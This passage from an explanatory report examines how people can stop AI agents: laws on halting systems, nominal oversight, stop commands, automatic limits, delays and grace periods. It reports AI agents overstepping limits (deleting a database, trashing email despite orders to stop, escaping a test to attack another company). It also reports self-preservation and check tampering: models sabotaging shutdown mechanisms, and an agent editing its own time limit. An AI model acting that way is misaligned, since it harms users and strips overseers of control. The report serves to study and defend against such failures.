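2. Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.
3. Interpret that output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

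*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, points out that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how to reach one. Each provider has to work this out for its own system.

The duties fall on the system's provider and its deployer. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must monitor it, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Perez objects that these duties don't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what happens if the halt comes too late.

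No public authority can press the stop button. National authorities can make a company correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, but they may give the company up to 15 working days to do so.

### Which agents it covers, and from when

Gardhouse and colleagues describe two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates, or it may be used in one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III. Those areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

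Article 14 would not cover most of the agents in this report's examples. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the rules that apply to them. Agents that screen job applications or assess creditworthiness are high-risk, but those that write code, process refunds or pay invoices are not high-risk by default. Article 14 would therefore not normally cover the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

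Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days beforehand. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Under the amendment, systems meant only for purposes such as automation or convenience also no longer count as safety components.

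Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer could buy a recruitment agent in November 2027 and run it for years without the stop function Article 14 requires, although replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

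The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Nannini and colleagues found that the standard on human oversight was still a working draft in early 2026, and that the AI Office, the EU body that helps enforce the Act, had published no guidance on agents.

### Shutdown orders in South Korea and the United States

South Korea has had an emergency-shutdown provision since 2020, in a general law on digital services. The science minister may recommend that developers and providers adopt a shutdown function. The head of any central government agency may ask them to activate it to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. A company may therefore have to obey a shutdown request even though it was never required to build a shutdown function. Deleting a database would not normally count as imminent bodily harm.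 The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system, but it provides for research into how to implement the 2020 provision.

Perez found no US AI law that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. In June 2026, the government used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored full access on July 1.

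Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, with one cosponsor. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the agents without knowing where they came from. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after an incident of a kind defined in the bill.

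The bill went to the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection and had not become law as of early October. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

| | EU, Article 14 | South Korea, emergency shutdown | US, AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies from December 2027 | In force | Bill, not enacted |
| Must the system have a stop? | Yes, if high-risk | No, the minister can only recommend it | Yes, for large developers |
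| Who uses or orders it? | The deployer's overseer | Head of any central government agency | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When? | When the overseer decides to | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | After a defined incident |

Only Article 14 concerns a person watching one system at work. A government order takes far longer than a nine-second deletion, so it is useful mainly against a system that would otherwise keep doing harm.

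### The argument for nominal control

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report for the research institute Data & Society, draw on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents. They call oversight "nominal" when users get a pause button, an approval prompt or a progress report but not the knowledge and control they need to act on it. Applied to the law, the argument runs:

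1. A provider meets its legal duty by supplying a stop.
2. A stop helps only someone who can use it in time.
3. Fast agents often leave nobody that much time.
4. A provider can therefore comply with the law while nobody has control.

Article 14 requires more than a stop button. The button is one item in a list of five, all of which serve a general duty to make oversight effective. If an agent can do serious harm faster than any person can react, a provider who adds only a button has arguably not met that duty. Nannini and colleagues are similarly strict about another problem, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace.

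In practice, many providers will probably treat having a stop button as enough until a standard or a court decision settles what "effectively" means for an agent. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for judgment, and the provider makes that judgment first. An inspector can also check in a minute that a button exists, whereas checking that people can use it in time takes an experiment.

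The second premise leaves out stops that no person has to press. Software can halt an agent when spending passes a limit, and Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself and then call a person. The Act's introductory text supports such designs, since it refers to built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

That condition matters because an agent may tamper with a limit it can access. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test in which Sakana AI, a software company, set a time limit on the experiments of a scientific research agent. When experiments ran too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

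A late stop can also keep an agent from repeating an error, as with the photographer's folders. Suppose a recruitment agent misreads a job requirement and starts to reject 300 suitable applicants by email, one every five seconds. If the recruiter stops it after three minutes, 36 people have received a wrong rejection and 264 have not. The same stop would prevent nothing if the agent had sent all 300 emails with a single command.

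In another respect the second premise is too generous, because even people with plenty of time may not use a stop. On February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes, though two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked.

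Trained professionals with clear instructions can fail in a similar way. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to go around and try again.

The third premise holds for only some harms. After the agent issued its command, PocketOS had a fraction of a second to stop it. A recruitment agent that ranks older applicants too low may do most of its harm over weeks, and someone who reviews its decisions every evening could stop it after one day. The Act thus requires a stop for several uses in which harm can build up slowly, but usually not for coding agents, which can destroy a database at once.

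Some fast harms can also be detected before they happen. Perez describes an experiment in which a simple monitoring program detected 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. At one call every four or five seconds, that is 15 to 18 seconds of warning. Software could act on it at once, and a person who responds in ten seconds would often be in time, unless false alarms had led them to ignore the program.

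These replies narrow the conclusion, but it is still serious. A provider may supply a working stop, and an inspector may accept it, even though nobody can use it in time to prevent some of the worst things the agent can do. The recruiter has real control when the agent sends 300 emails separately, but only nominal control when one command sends them all.

### Who takes the blame

Passi and Singh warn that users who lack control may still be blamed for failures that others caused, becoming "liability sponges" or "moral crumple zones". They quote OpenAI, which told users when announcing an agent feature that "you're always in control" because they could interrupt it or stop its tasks at any point. If something goes wrong, a company can easily say that the user should have stopped it.

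Perez makes the same charge against the legal focus on oversight, citing Melanie Fink's commentary on Article 14, among others. According to Perez, Fink reads the article as treating the human overseer as a "fail safe", the last protection when others have failed. Perez also describes Ben Green's 2022 study of 41 policies that require human oversight. Green concluded that such policies make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform. On this view, nominal oversight harms the public as well as the overseer, because it makes a risky system easier to defend.

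Article 14 of the Act puts its duties on organizations and does not make the individual overseer liable, but it does not protect that person from blame by an employer, a court or the press. Legal duties can also pass to a company that is less able to stop the system. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, can take over the provider's duties, even though the original developer may still run the model.

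Blaming the overseer is sometimes partly fair. The safety driver in Tempe would probably have had time to respond if she had been watching the road, but nobody at PocketOS could have stopped the deletion once the agent requested it. An investigator should therefore ask whether an overseer doing the job properly could have changed the outcome. If not, whoever decided to rely on an overseer is responsible.

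### What stopped harmful AI systems in practice

Perez also studied how often anything stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and the other 1,400 for the study. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately read up to eight reports on each incident and recorded what, if anything, stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements by adjudication and preset rules, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

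Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%. The other 241 stops came mostly from institutions:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

These figures count interrupted systems, whether or not the interruption prevented harm. Perez counts Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash as a stop, although it came too late for the woman the car had hit. This is hard to reconcile with Perez's treatment of a shopping mall that withdrew its security robots within days after one collided with a child. Perez counts that as no stop because the harm was already complete.

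Perez asked whether anything could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where nothing did. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked legal authority, meaning that the technical means existed but nobody had a clear power or duty to use them. The other 126 lacked the technology.

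Agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps with limited supervision, showed the opposite pattern.

| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

This is evidence for laws like Article 14, because if agentic systems often have no workable stop, a duty to build one addresses a real gap, even if it is not enough by itself. But the study's "agentic" systems include self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, so the study gives little direct evidence about agents that delete files or send email. Agentic systems were also stopped more often than others, and Perez cannot tell whether that is because institutions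 were warier of them or because they were more dangerous.

The overall share of incidents without a stop is high, at 80%, partly because the database may miss cases in which someone stopped an agent before it did harm. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often live intervention fails.

Using language models to classify the incidents adds further uncertainty. In 80% of incidents, Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. They agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it, which weakens the comparison in the table. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and changed the classification of five.

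The finding that legal authority was usually missing depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to treat harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Claude referred to that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 counted as technical instead, which is an extreme assumption, the legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. The pattern for agentic systems depends less on this rule, because few of their gaps counted as legal.

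The count of 340 unused stops is also uncertain. The models often gave different classifications of whether a stop had been available or merely possible, and Perez counted it as available when no other rule applied. The figure still supports the point from the escalator example that people may leave a stop unused for reasons other than lack of time.

### Forty sets of rules

Perez then examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Those seven come from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, stop requirements may look rarer than they otherwise would. Counting those thirteen as one gives seven out of 28.

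Only three of the seven concern stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's shutdown provision and Vietnam's AI law, which has been in force since March 2026. The others mostly suspend a service or end a customer's right to use it. Vietnam's law sets out most clearly who is responsible for what. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and a government agency can order them to suspend or recall it.

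None of the forty fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what records they must keep or when the system may restart. This matters for agents because one company may run the model, another the software and a third the service the agent acts on. Perez also found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one already running.

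### What to ask for instead of a button

A regulator or auditor could borrow the approach of Britain's nuclear inspectors, who do not let a plant rely on early operator action unless its owner makes a case for it. A company that relies on a person to stop an agent would have to show that the person can do so. For the recruitment agent, an auditor could ask for:

- a list of the harmful actions the agent can take, with the time each one leaves for a person to act and the time that overseers took in realistic tests;
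- a demonstration that the stop leaves the agent in a safe state, with a record of which applicants it has already rejected;
- proof that software limits work when nobody responds, and that the agent cannot change them;
- evidence that the overseer has the time, training, authority and expertise that Passi and Singh consider necessary;
- a history of past stops, including those that came too late;
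- the name of the person who may restart the agent, and the evidence they need before doing so.

The deployer may not have all of this information, because the provider knows most about how the system works. Perez proposes giving deployers access to the provider's test procedures, and having them report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities at the same time. The current text requires deployers to inform the provider first.

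If the evidence shows that nobody could stop a certain action in time, the auditor should not count the button as a safeguard for that action and should ask for another one. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay before specified actions become final, except where waiting is dangerous. For example, a bank would hold a transfer, a deleted file would stay recoverable, or a message would stay in the outbox. If the 300 rejection emails stayed there for an hour, the recruiter would have time to read a few, notice the mistake and cancel the rest.

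## Building a stop that takes effect

A person who notices an agent's mistake in time still needs a stop that works. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, did not have one at hand when her email agent went wrong in February 2026. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers and direct through messaging apps. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini at home, and she was following it on her phone.

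### What happened in Yue's inbox

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident and a screenshot of the chat. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. By 6:00 p.m. it was running commands to move old mail to the trash, and she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and one of its commands contained the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), she later told the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

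The chat shows times only to the minute, so her first and third orders to stop were between one and three minutes apart. At one call every four or five seconds, an agent can make 12 to 45 calls in that time. The halt time was even longer because it includes her run to the computer. The damage was probably reversible, since email services usually keep trashed messages for a few weeks, but the stop would have been just as slow if the agent had been deleting them permanently.

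Yue blamed the deletions on compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold the conversation and everything the agent has read. When the window fills up, the harness replaces older text with a summary. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which presumably never filled the window. Afterward the agent saved the instruction in a file that survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. This makes the instruction harder to lose, but the model can still fail to follow it.

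The stop messages probably failed because of how OpenClaw sorted incoming text. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made soon after the incident, shows that the software had previously ended a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of Yue's messages matched, so the software would have treated them as ordinary text for the model. By default, ordinary messages waited until the current run had ended, according to OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's January documentation. The agent would then have read "STOP OPENCLAW" only after it had finished clearing the inbox. Yue's version and settings are not public, so this explanation is an inference, but if it is right, the single word "stop" would have worked.

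The code change added two of Yue's messages, "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", to the list. One of the change's tests still required the software to ignore "do not do that", but the notes for a test release soon afterward, OpenClaw (2026), include that phrase too. The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* has 20 English phrases but does not include "stop deleting my email".

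### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

A stop sent as a message works only if the model receives it, interprets it as an order and then makes no further calls. An enforced stop acts outside the model, for example by ending the agent's processes, revoking its credentials or closing its network access. Perez points out that the harness that carries out the model's requests is conventional software, so people can stop it whatever the model outputs.

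The two kinds of stop can look the same to the user. When an OpenClaw user types "stop", ordinary code recognizes the word and ends the run without involving the model, which makes this an enforced stop. But if the user types "please leave my inbox alone", the model has to interpret the sentence and decide what to do.

OpenClaw now tries to pass ordinary messages to the model during a run, but according to its *Steering queue* page, these messages do not interrupt a call already in progress. If the agent has started several calls in parallel, all of them finish before the message reaches the model. The page also warns that a stop request written in everyday language does not confirm that anything has stopped. The stop commands use a separate path and report what happened.

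Models may also disobey a message they have read. Perez cites a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. Most models resisted more when the researchers put the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. These tests were artificial and the models are now old. In a benchmark of more realistic situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Yue's case suggests that a message stop can also fail because the message never reaches the model.

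An agent can also obey the wrong person. In another case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. The software should therefore require a login before it carries out a destructive order. But if pausing is harmless, anyone who sees a problem should be able to pause the agent, and only the restart needs a login.

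Each way of enforcing a stop leaves a gap. Ending the agent's processes does not recall a request that another company has already accepted. Revoking a credential blocks new requests to one service, but some services keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, and the agent may have another credential, as PocketOS's agent did. Closing network access blocks every outside service at once, but the agent can still delete files on its own computer. A company that needs a dependable stop will probably want all three. Supervisors must also be able to use them from wherever they are, unlike Yue, whose enforced stop was in another room.

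### What else has to stop

Halt time lasts until the agent's effects cease, which may be well after the model goes quiet. The current call may still be running, and more calls may be waiting behind it. Helper agents may be working on parts of the task. A scheduled job may start the agent again at midnight, and other services may be processing requests they have already accepted. If all of these begin to shut down together, then:

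halt time = time for the stop to arrive + longest time that any activity takes to end

Suppose a stop takes 2 seconds to travel from a phone to the harness. The current call then takes 3 seconds to end, a helper agent takes 8, and the payment company takes 40 to finish a batch it has accepted. These waits run at the same time, so the halt time is 42 seconds, which is the 2 seconds of travel plus the 40 for the batch. Smaller batches or a way to cancel a batch would shorten it, but a faster helper would not.

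The order also matters, because if the harness ends the current call before it clears the queue, the next queued call may start. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes a stop that, for this reason, cancels waiting work before active work.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* shows that one command may have to stop many separate pieces of work. When a user sends "/stop" in the chat where the task began, the software ends the work in that session, clears its queues and cancels the helper agents below it. It then reports how many helpers it stopped and how many it failed to stop, so the user knows whether to keep trying. Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background keep running, and the user has to end them separately. OpenClaw also runs scheduled jobs in their own queue, so a stop in one conversation may not reach them.

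Yue's remedy may be less final today, because OpenClaw now resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) presents this as a reliability improvement. It helps after a power failure, but if a user kills the processes in a panic and then restarts the computer, helper agents could resume their work. An explicit stop prevents this, because the software treats it as permanent. Someone who has had to kill the processes instead should revoke the agent's credentials before turning anything back on.

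### Four kinds of stop

Even a stop that reaches everything can leave work half finished. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop: simple, as on an escalator; sequenced, as in a chemical plant; networked, as on a railway; and distributed, where no single party can halt the whole system. Perez places agentic AI in the distributed group but notes that real cases can combine features of several. A small job for one agent may need only a simple stop.

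A **simple** stop is safe at any moment. A file migration allows this if the agent copies every file, checks each copy against the original, and deletes the originals only after all the checks have passed. A halt during copying leaves at worst one incomplete copy, with its original still in place. A halt during deletion leaves some unnecessary originals. Either way, every file exists in at least one complete, checked copy. The photographer's agent lacked this guarantee because it was about to delete originals whose copies had failed.

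**Sequenced.** Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the explosion that the operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut it down in a set order. Standards for machinery likewise distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop that ends with one. A payment run needs the controlled version:

1. The software blocks new payments.
2. It waits for the bank's answer on the current payment and records it.
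3. It withdraws the agent's access to the bank.

If the bank has not answered after, say, 30 seconds, the software withdraws access anyway and marks that payment as unknown. In the safe state, no new payment can go out and the record lists every invoice as paid, unpaid or unknown. Someone must then check the unknown payments before restarting the run. A unique reference on each payment also helps, if the bank refuses to pay the same reference twice.

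When agents are networked, stopping one can require stopping others, just as the trains behind a stopped train must stop too, and drivers and controllers must coordinate. Suppose a shop uses three helper agents to move to a new website. One copies customer accounts, another updates prices, and a third emails customers to say that the new site is ready. If only the first helper were stopped, the emails would send customers to a site where they have no account. The copying might also resume, because a coordinating agent could treat the stop as a crash and start a replacement. The stop should therefore begin with the coordinator, followed by the helper that sends emails and then the other two. In the safe state, the old site still works, no helper is running, and a record shows what each one completed.

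A distributed stop depends on several companies, each of which can halt only its own part, such as the model, the harness or the bank account. In an extreme example, agents escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. Of the about 1,200 agents in the test, 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems, but OpenAI took four more days to trace the attack to its test. An organization using an agent can prepare by finding out who can cut each connection, how to reach them at night and how long they take.

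### Six ways a stop can fail

Perez also gives six scenarios in which a stop fails for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Scenario | Why the stop fails | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sells investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations | The sales are fast and hard to reverse | Automatic limit on sales |
| A connected oven overheats while only a child is present | The child has no account with which to stop it | Physical switch that anyone can use |
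| An agent diverts power from the plants that supply a country's drinking water | The plants stay down after the agent stops | Backup supply that does not depend on the agent |
| A system bypasses the safeguards on a model's dangerous capabilities | The system may hide evidence or resist | Controls and logs that the system cannot alter |
| An assistant drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps | No single step justifies a stop | Limits on totals over a longer period |
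| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach | The pilot could abandon the approach but does not | Warning that is hard to ignore |

Yue's case is closest to the oven. She had the right to stop the agent and decided quickly, but she had no control on her phone that she knew would work. With a stop button in the chat, connected to the harness instead of the model, she wouldn't have had to guess which word would stop it.

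### Limits that stop the agent first

In the investment scenario, no stop button would be fast enough. An automatic limit halts the agent when some total passes a threshold and then alerts a person, who can investigate without a deadline.

Chemical plants have worked this way for decades. Sensors measure pressure or temperature, and when a reading crosses a threshold, a separate system closes valves and brings the plant to a safe state. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also triggers the shutdown, so the plant doesn't keep running unprotected if the safety system breaks.

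For an email agent, a small program called a gateway can do this job. The gateway stands between the agent and the mail service and holds the only password. The agent sends each request to the gateway, which counts the messages affected, adds them to the day's total, and forwards the request only if the new total is within the limit. Otherwise it refuses the request, blocks all further deletions and notifies the owner. If the gateway crashes, the agent cannot delete anything.

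The agent must not be able to change the gateway. Perez describes malware that attackers designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Investigators discovered it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An agent that can edit its own limit creates a similar weakness, even without hostile intent.

Suppose the email agent goes wrong and sends a command every five seconds, each trashing 20 messages. With a limit of 100 messages a day, the gateway forwards five commands and refuses the sixth, 25 seconds after the first. Without the limit, an owner whose stop took effect after three minutes would lose 720 messages. The limit also lets the gateway refuse a single command to trash all 5,000 messages before any are lost.

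A limit on recipients would have worked in the same way for the recruitment agent that sent 300 rejection emails, and a limit on spending can cap a payment run. But a limit helps only if the number it counts reflects the amount of harm. PocketOS's agent made a single deletion request, so a limit of 100 deletions, or even two, would not have stopped it.

### False stops and missed stops

A lower limit prevents more damage but also interrupts more legitimate work. Suppose the email agent runs on 250 days a year and goes wrong on one of them. Each false stop costs the owner five minutes, and each wrongly trashed message takes one minute to find and restore. With invented but plausible figures for how often an ordinary day exceeds each limit, the yearly cost is:

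| Daily limit | False stops | Minutes on false stops | Messages wrongly trashed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| 60 | 15 | 75 | 60 | 135 |
| 100 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

A limit of 100 is best here, though only slightly better than 60. If the agent went wrong three times a year, 60 would be best, at 255 minutes. If the agent deleted messages permanently and each loss took ten minutes of the owner's time instead of one, the best of the four limits would be 20, even though it would cause a false stop about once every four working days. The right limit depends on how often the agent fails and how reversible its actions are. An owner who has just installed an agent can only guess how often it will fail, so it makes sense to start with a low limit and raise it as evidence accumulates.

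The table also holds only if the owner investigates every stop properly. After 59 false stops, the owner may well press "resume" on the sixtieth without looking, and a low limit would then provide only weak protection.

Some false stops do far more harm than a five-minute delay. A payment agent that halts the evening before payday may leave employees without their wages. Escalators have the same problem, since an emergency stop can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Escalator designers make false stops less dangerous with a "glide stop", which slows the steps gently, but they use it only for halts that are not emergencies. Payment software could similarly have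 two thresholds. At the lower one, it would hold back unusual payments but let wages through, and at the higher one, it would halt everything.

Limits also miss harms that stay small each day. An agent that wrongly trashes ten messages a day on top of its normal work may never reach a daily limit of 100, yet it would lose 2,500 in a year. A monthly limit would reveal this only if ten extra messages a day stood out from the normal variation. Otherwise, the owner will find the mistake only by looking through the trash before the mail service empties it.

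## Slowing agents with delays, rate limits and grace periods

Stopping an agent prevents only the actions it has not yet taken, so a slower agent can do less damage before it is stopped. Suppose an email agent starts deleting the wrong messages at one per second, and its owner stops it three minutes later. The owner loses 180 messages, but would have lost only 18 if the agent had been limited to six deletions a minute.

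A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take in a given period, which reduces the damage it can do before someone stops it. A delay makes each action wait before it takes effect, so that someone can cancel it. A grace period lets an action take effect but keeps it reversible for a fixed time, as when an email service keeps deleted messages in the trash.

| Arrangement | Messages lost for good |
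|---|---|
| No slowing | 180 |
| One-minute delay before each deletion | 120 |
| Four-minute delay before each deletion | 0 |
| Limit of six deletions a minute | 18 |
| 24-hour grace period | 0, if the owner restores them within the day |

The delays help only if stopping the agent also cancels the pending deletions. Otherwise all 180 go through after the agent has stopped.

A delay or a grace period lengthens the time before harm occurs, but a rate limit does not, because the first message disappears just as quickly. A rate limit therefore could not have saved PocketOS's database, though a delay or a grace period could have.

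### Setting the numbers

All three settings depend on how long people take to respond and, as with drivers, the slow responses matter more than the typical one. Suppose the owner of the email agent runs 20 drills on a test mailbox. Half the responses take less than 25 seconds, and 19 of the 20 take less than 90. The stop then needs 5 seconds to work. For the delay:

delay ≥ slow response time + halt time

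This gives 95 seconds. A delay of 30 seconds, based on the typical response, would be too short about half the time.

The rate limit also depends on how much the owner can afford to lose:

rate limit ≤ acceptable loss ÷ (time before the first visible sign + slow response time + halt time)

If the owner could accept losing 15 messages and would see the first wrong deletion at once, the limit would be 15 deletions in 95 seconds, or about nine a minute. If the first sign came two minutes after the first wrong deletion, the limit would have to be about four a minute.

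The time period a limit covers also matters. A limit of 540 deletions an hour allows the same average rate as nine a minute, but an agent deleting one message a second could use it up in nine minutes. At that speed, it would delete 95 messages before the owner's stop took effect.

A grace period has to last until somebody looks:

grace period ≥ longest gap between checks + time to find the mistake + time to undo it

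An owner who checks the trash every weekday morning goes 72 hours between checks over the weekend. If finding the mistake takes an hour and restoring the messages takes another, the grace period should be at least 74 hours. A 24-hour window would be slightly too short even in the middle of the week. Railway's 48-hour window would also be too short for some customers, because a volume deleted on Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon, before a company that closes for the weekend had noticed the deletion.

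In the drills, the owner was at the screen. A 95-second delay doesn't help an owner who is at lunch, but a grace period of several days does.

The three methods also have different drawbacks. If the agent has 5,000 old messages to delete at one a second, the job takes 83 minutes. Delaying each command by 95 seconds adds only 95 seconds to the whole job, because the agent can issue new commands while earlier ones wait. A limit of nine deletions a minute stretches the job to more than nine hours, which may be fine overnight. A grace period adds no time, but someone has to store the deleted data until it ends.

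Overlapping waits have a drawback, since the number of actions waiting at any moment is:

actions waiting = actions per second × seconds of delay

If each deletion is delayed by 95 seconds, an agent that makes one deletion a second will have 95 waiting. An owner who needs five seconds to check each one can check only 19 before the rest commit. The delay still works if the owner can see at a glance that something is wrong and cancel them all. If each deletion needs its own check, the agent also needs a rate limit. At nine deletions a minute, about 14 are waiting, and the owner can check them all in time.

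### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets have long experience with software that acts faster than people can follow. On August 1, 2012, an error at the American brokerage Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. The firm lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

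Knight had installed code for a new type of order on the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, where the new orders reactivated an old routine. That routine used to count the shares it traded and stop when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the routine, so it now kept sending orders indefinitely.

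In the 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the old routine. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not set them up as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The monitoring screen sounded no alarms, did not show the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too.

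The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At that average pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. A person who disconnected the system after a minute would have been far too late to keep to the limit, but would still have avoided about 98% of the final position. Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect, so they tried to diagnose the fault first.

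SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to check orders before sending them. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset total, as well as orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The total matters because each of Knight's orders could look normal by itself. The SEC also faulted the firm for not comparing the orders leaving the faulty system with those entering it. A similar check would work for many agents. If the refund agent's search returns 14 customers, for example, the software could refuse a fifteenth refund.

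### The five-second pause of May 2010

Exchanges can also slow all traders at once by pausing trading. The best-known example came during the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell 5% in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next 15, according to Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014).

A rate limit gives little protection if it rises with the activity it is supposed to restrain. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of a large investor who began at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of bet on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used a program with a kind of rate limit that was meant to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. FIA, a futures industry association, reported that volume in the half hour around the crash was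 ten times the average. The program could therefore sell about ten times as fast as on a normal day.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

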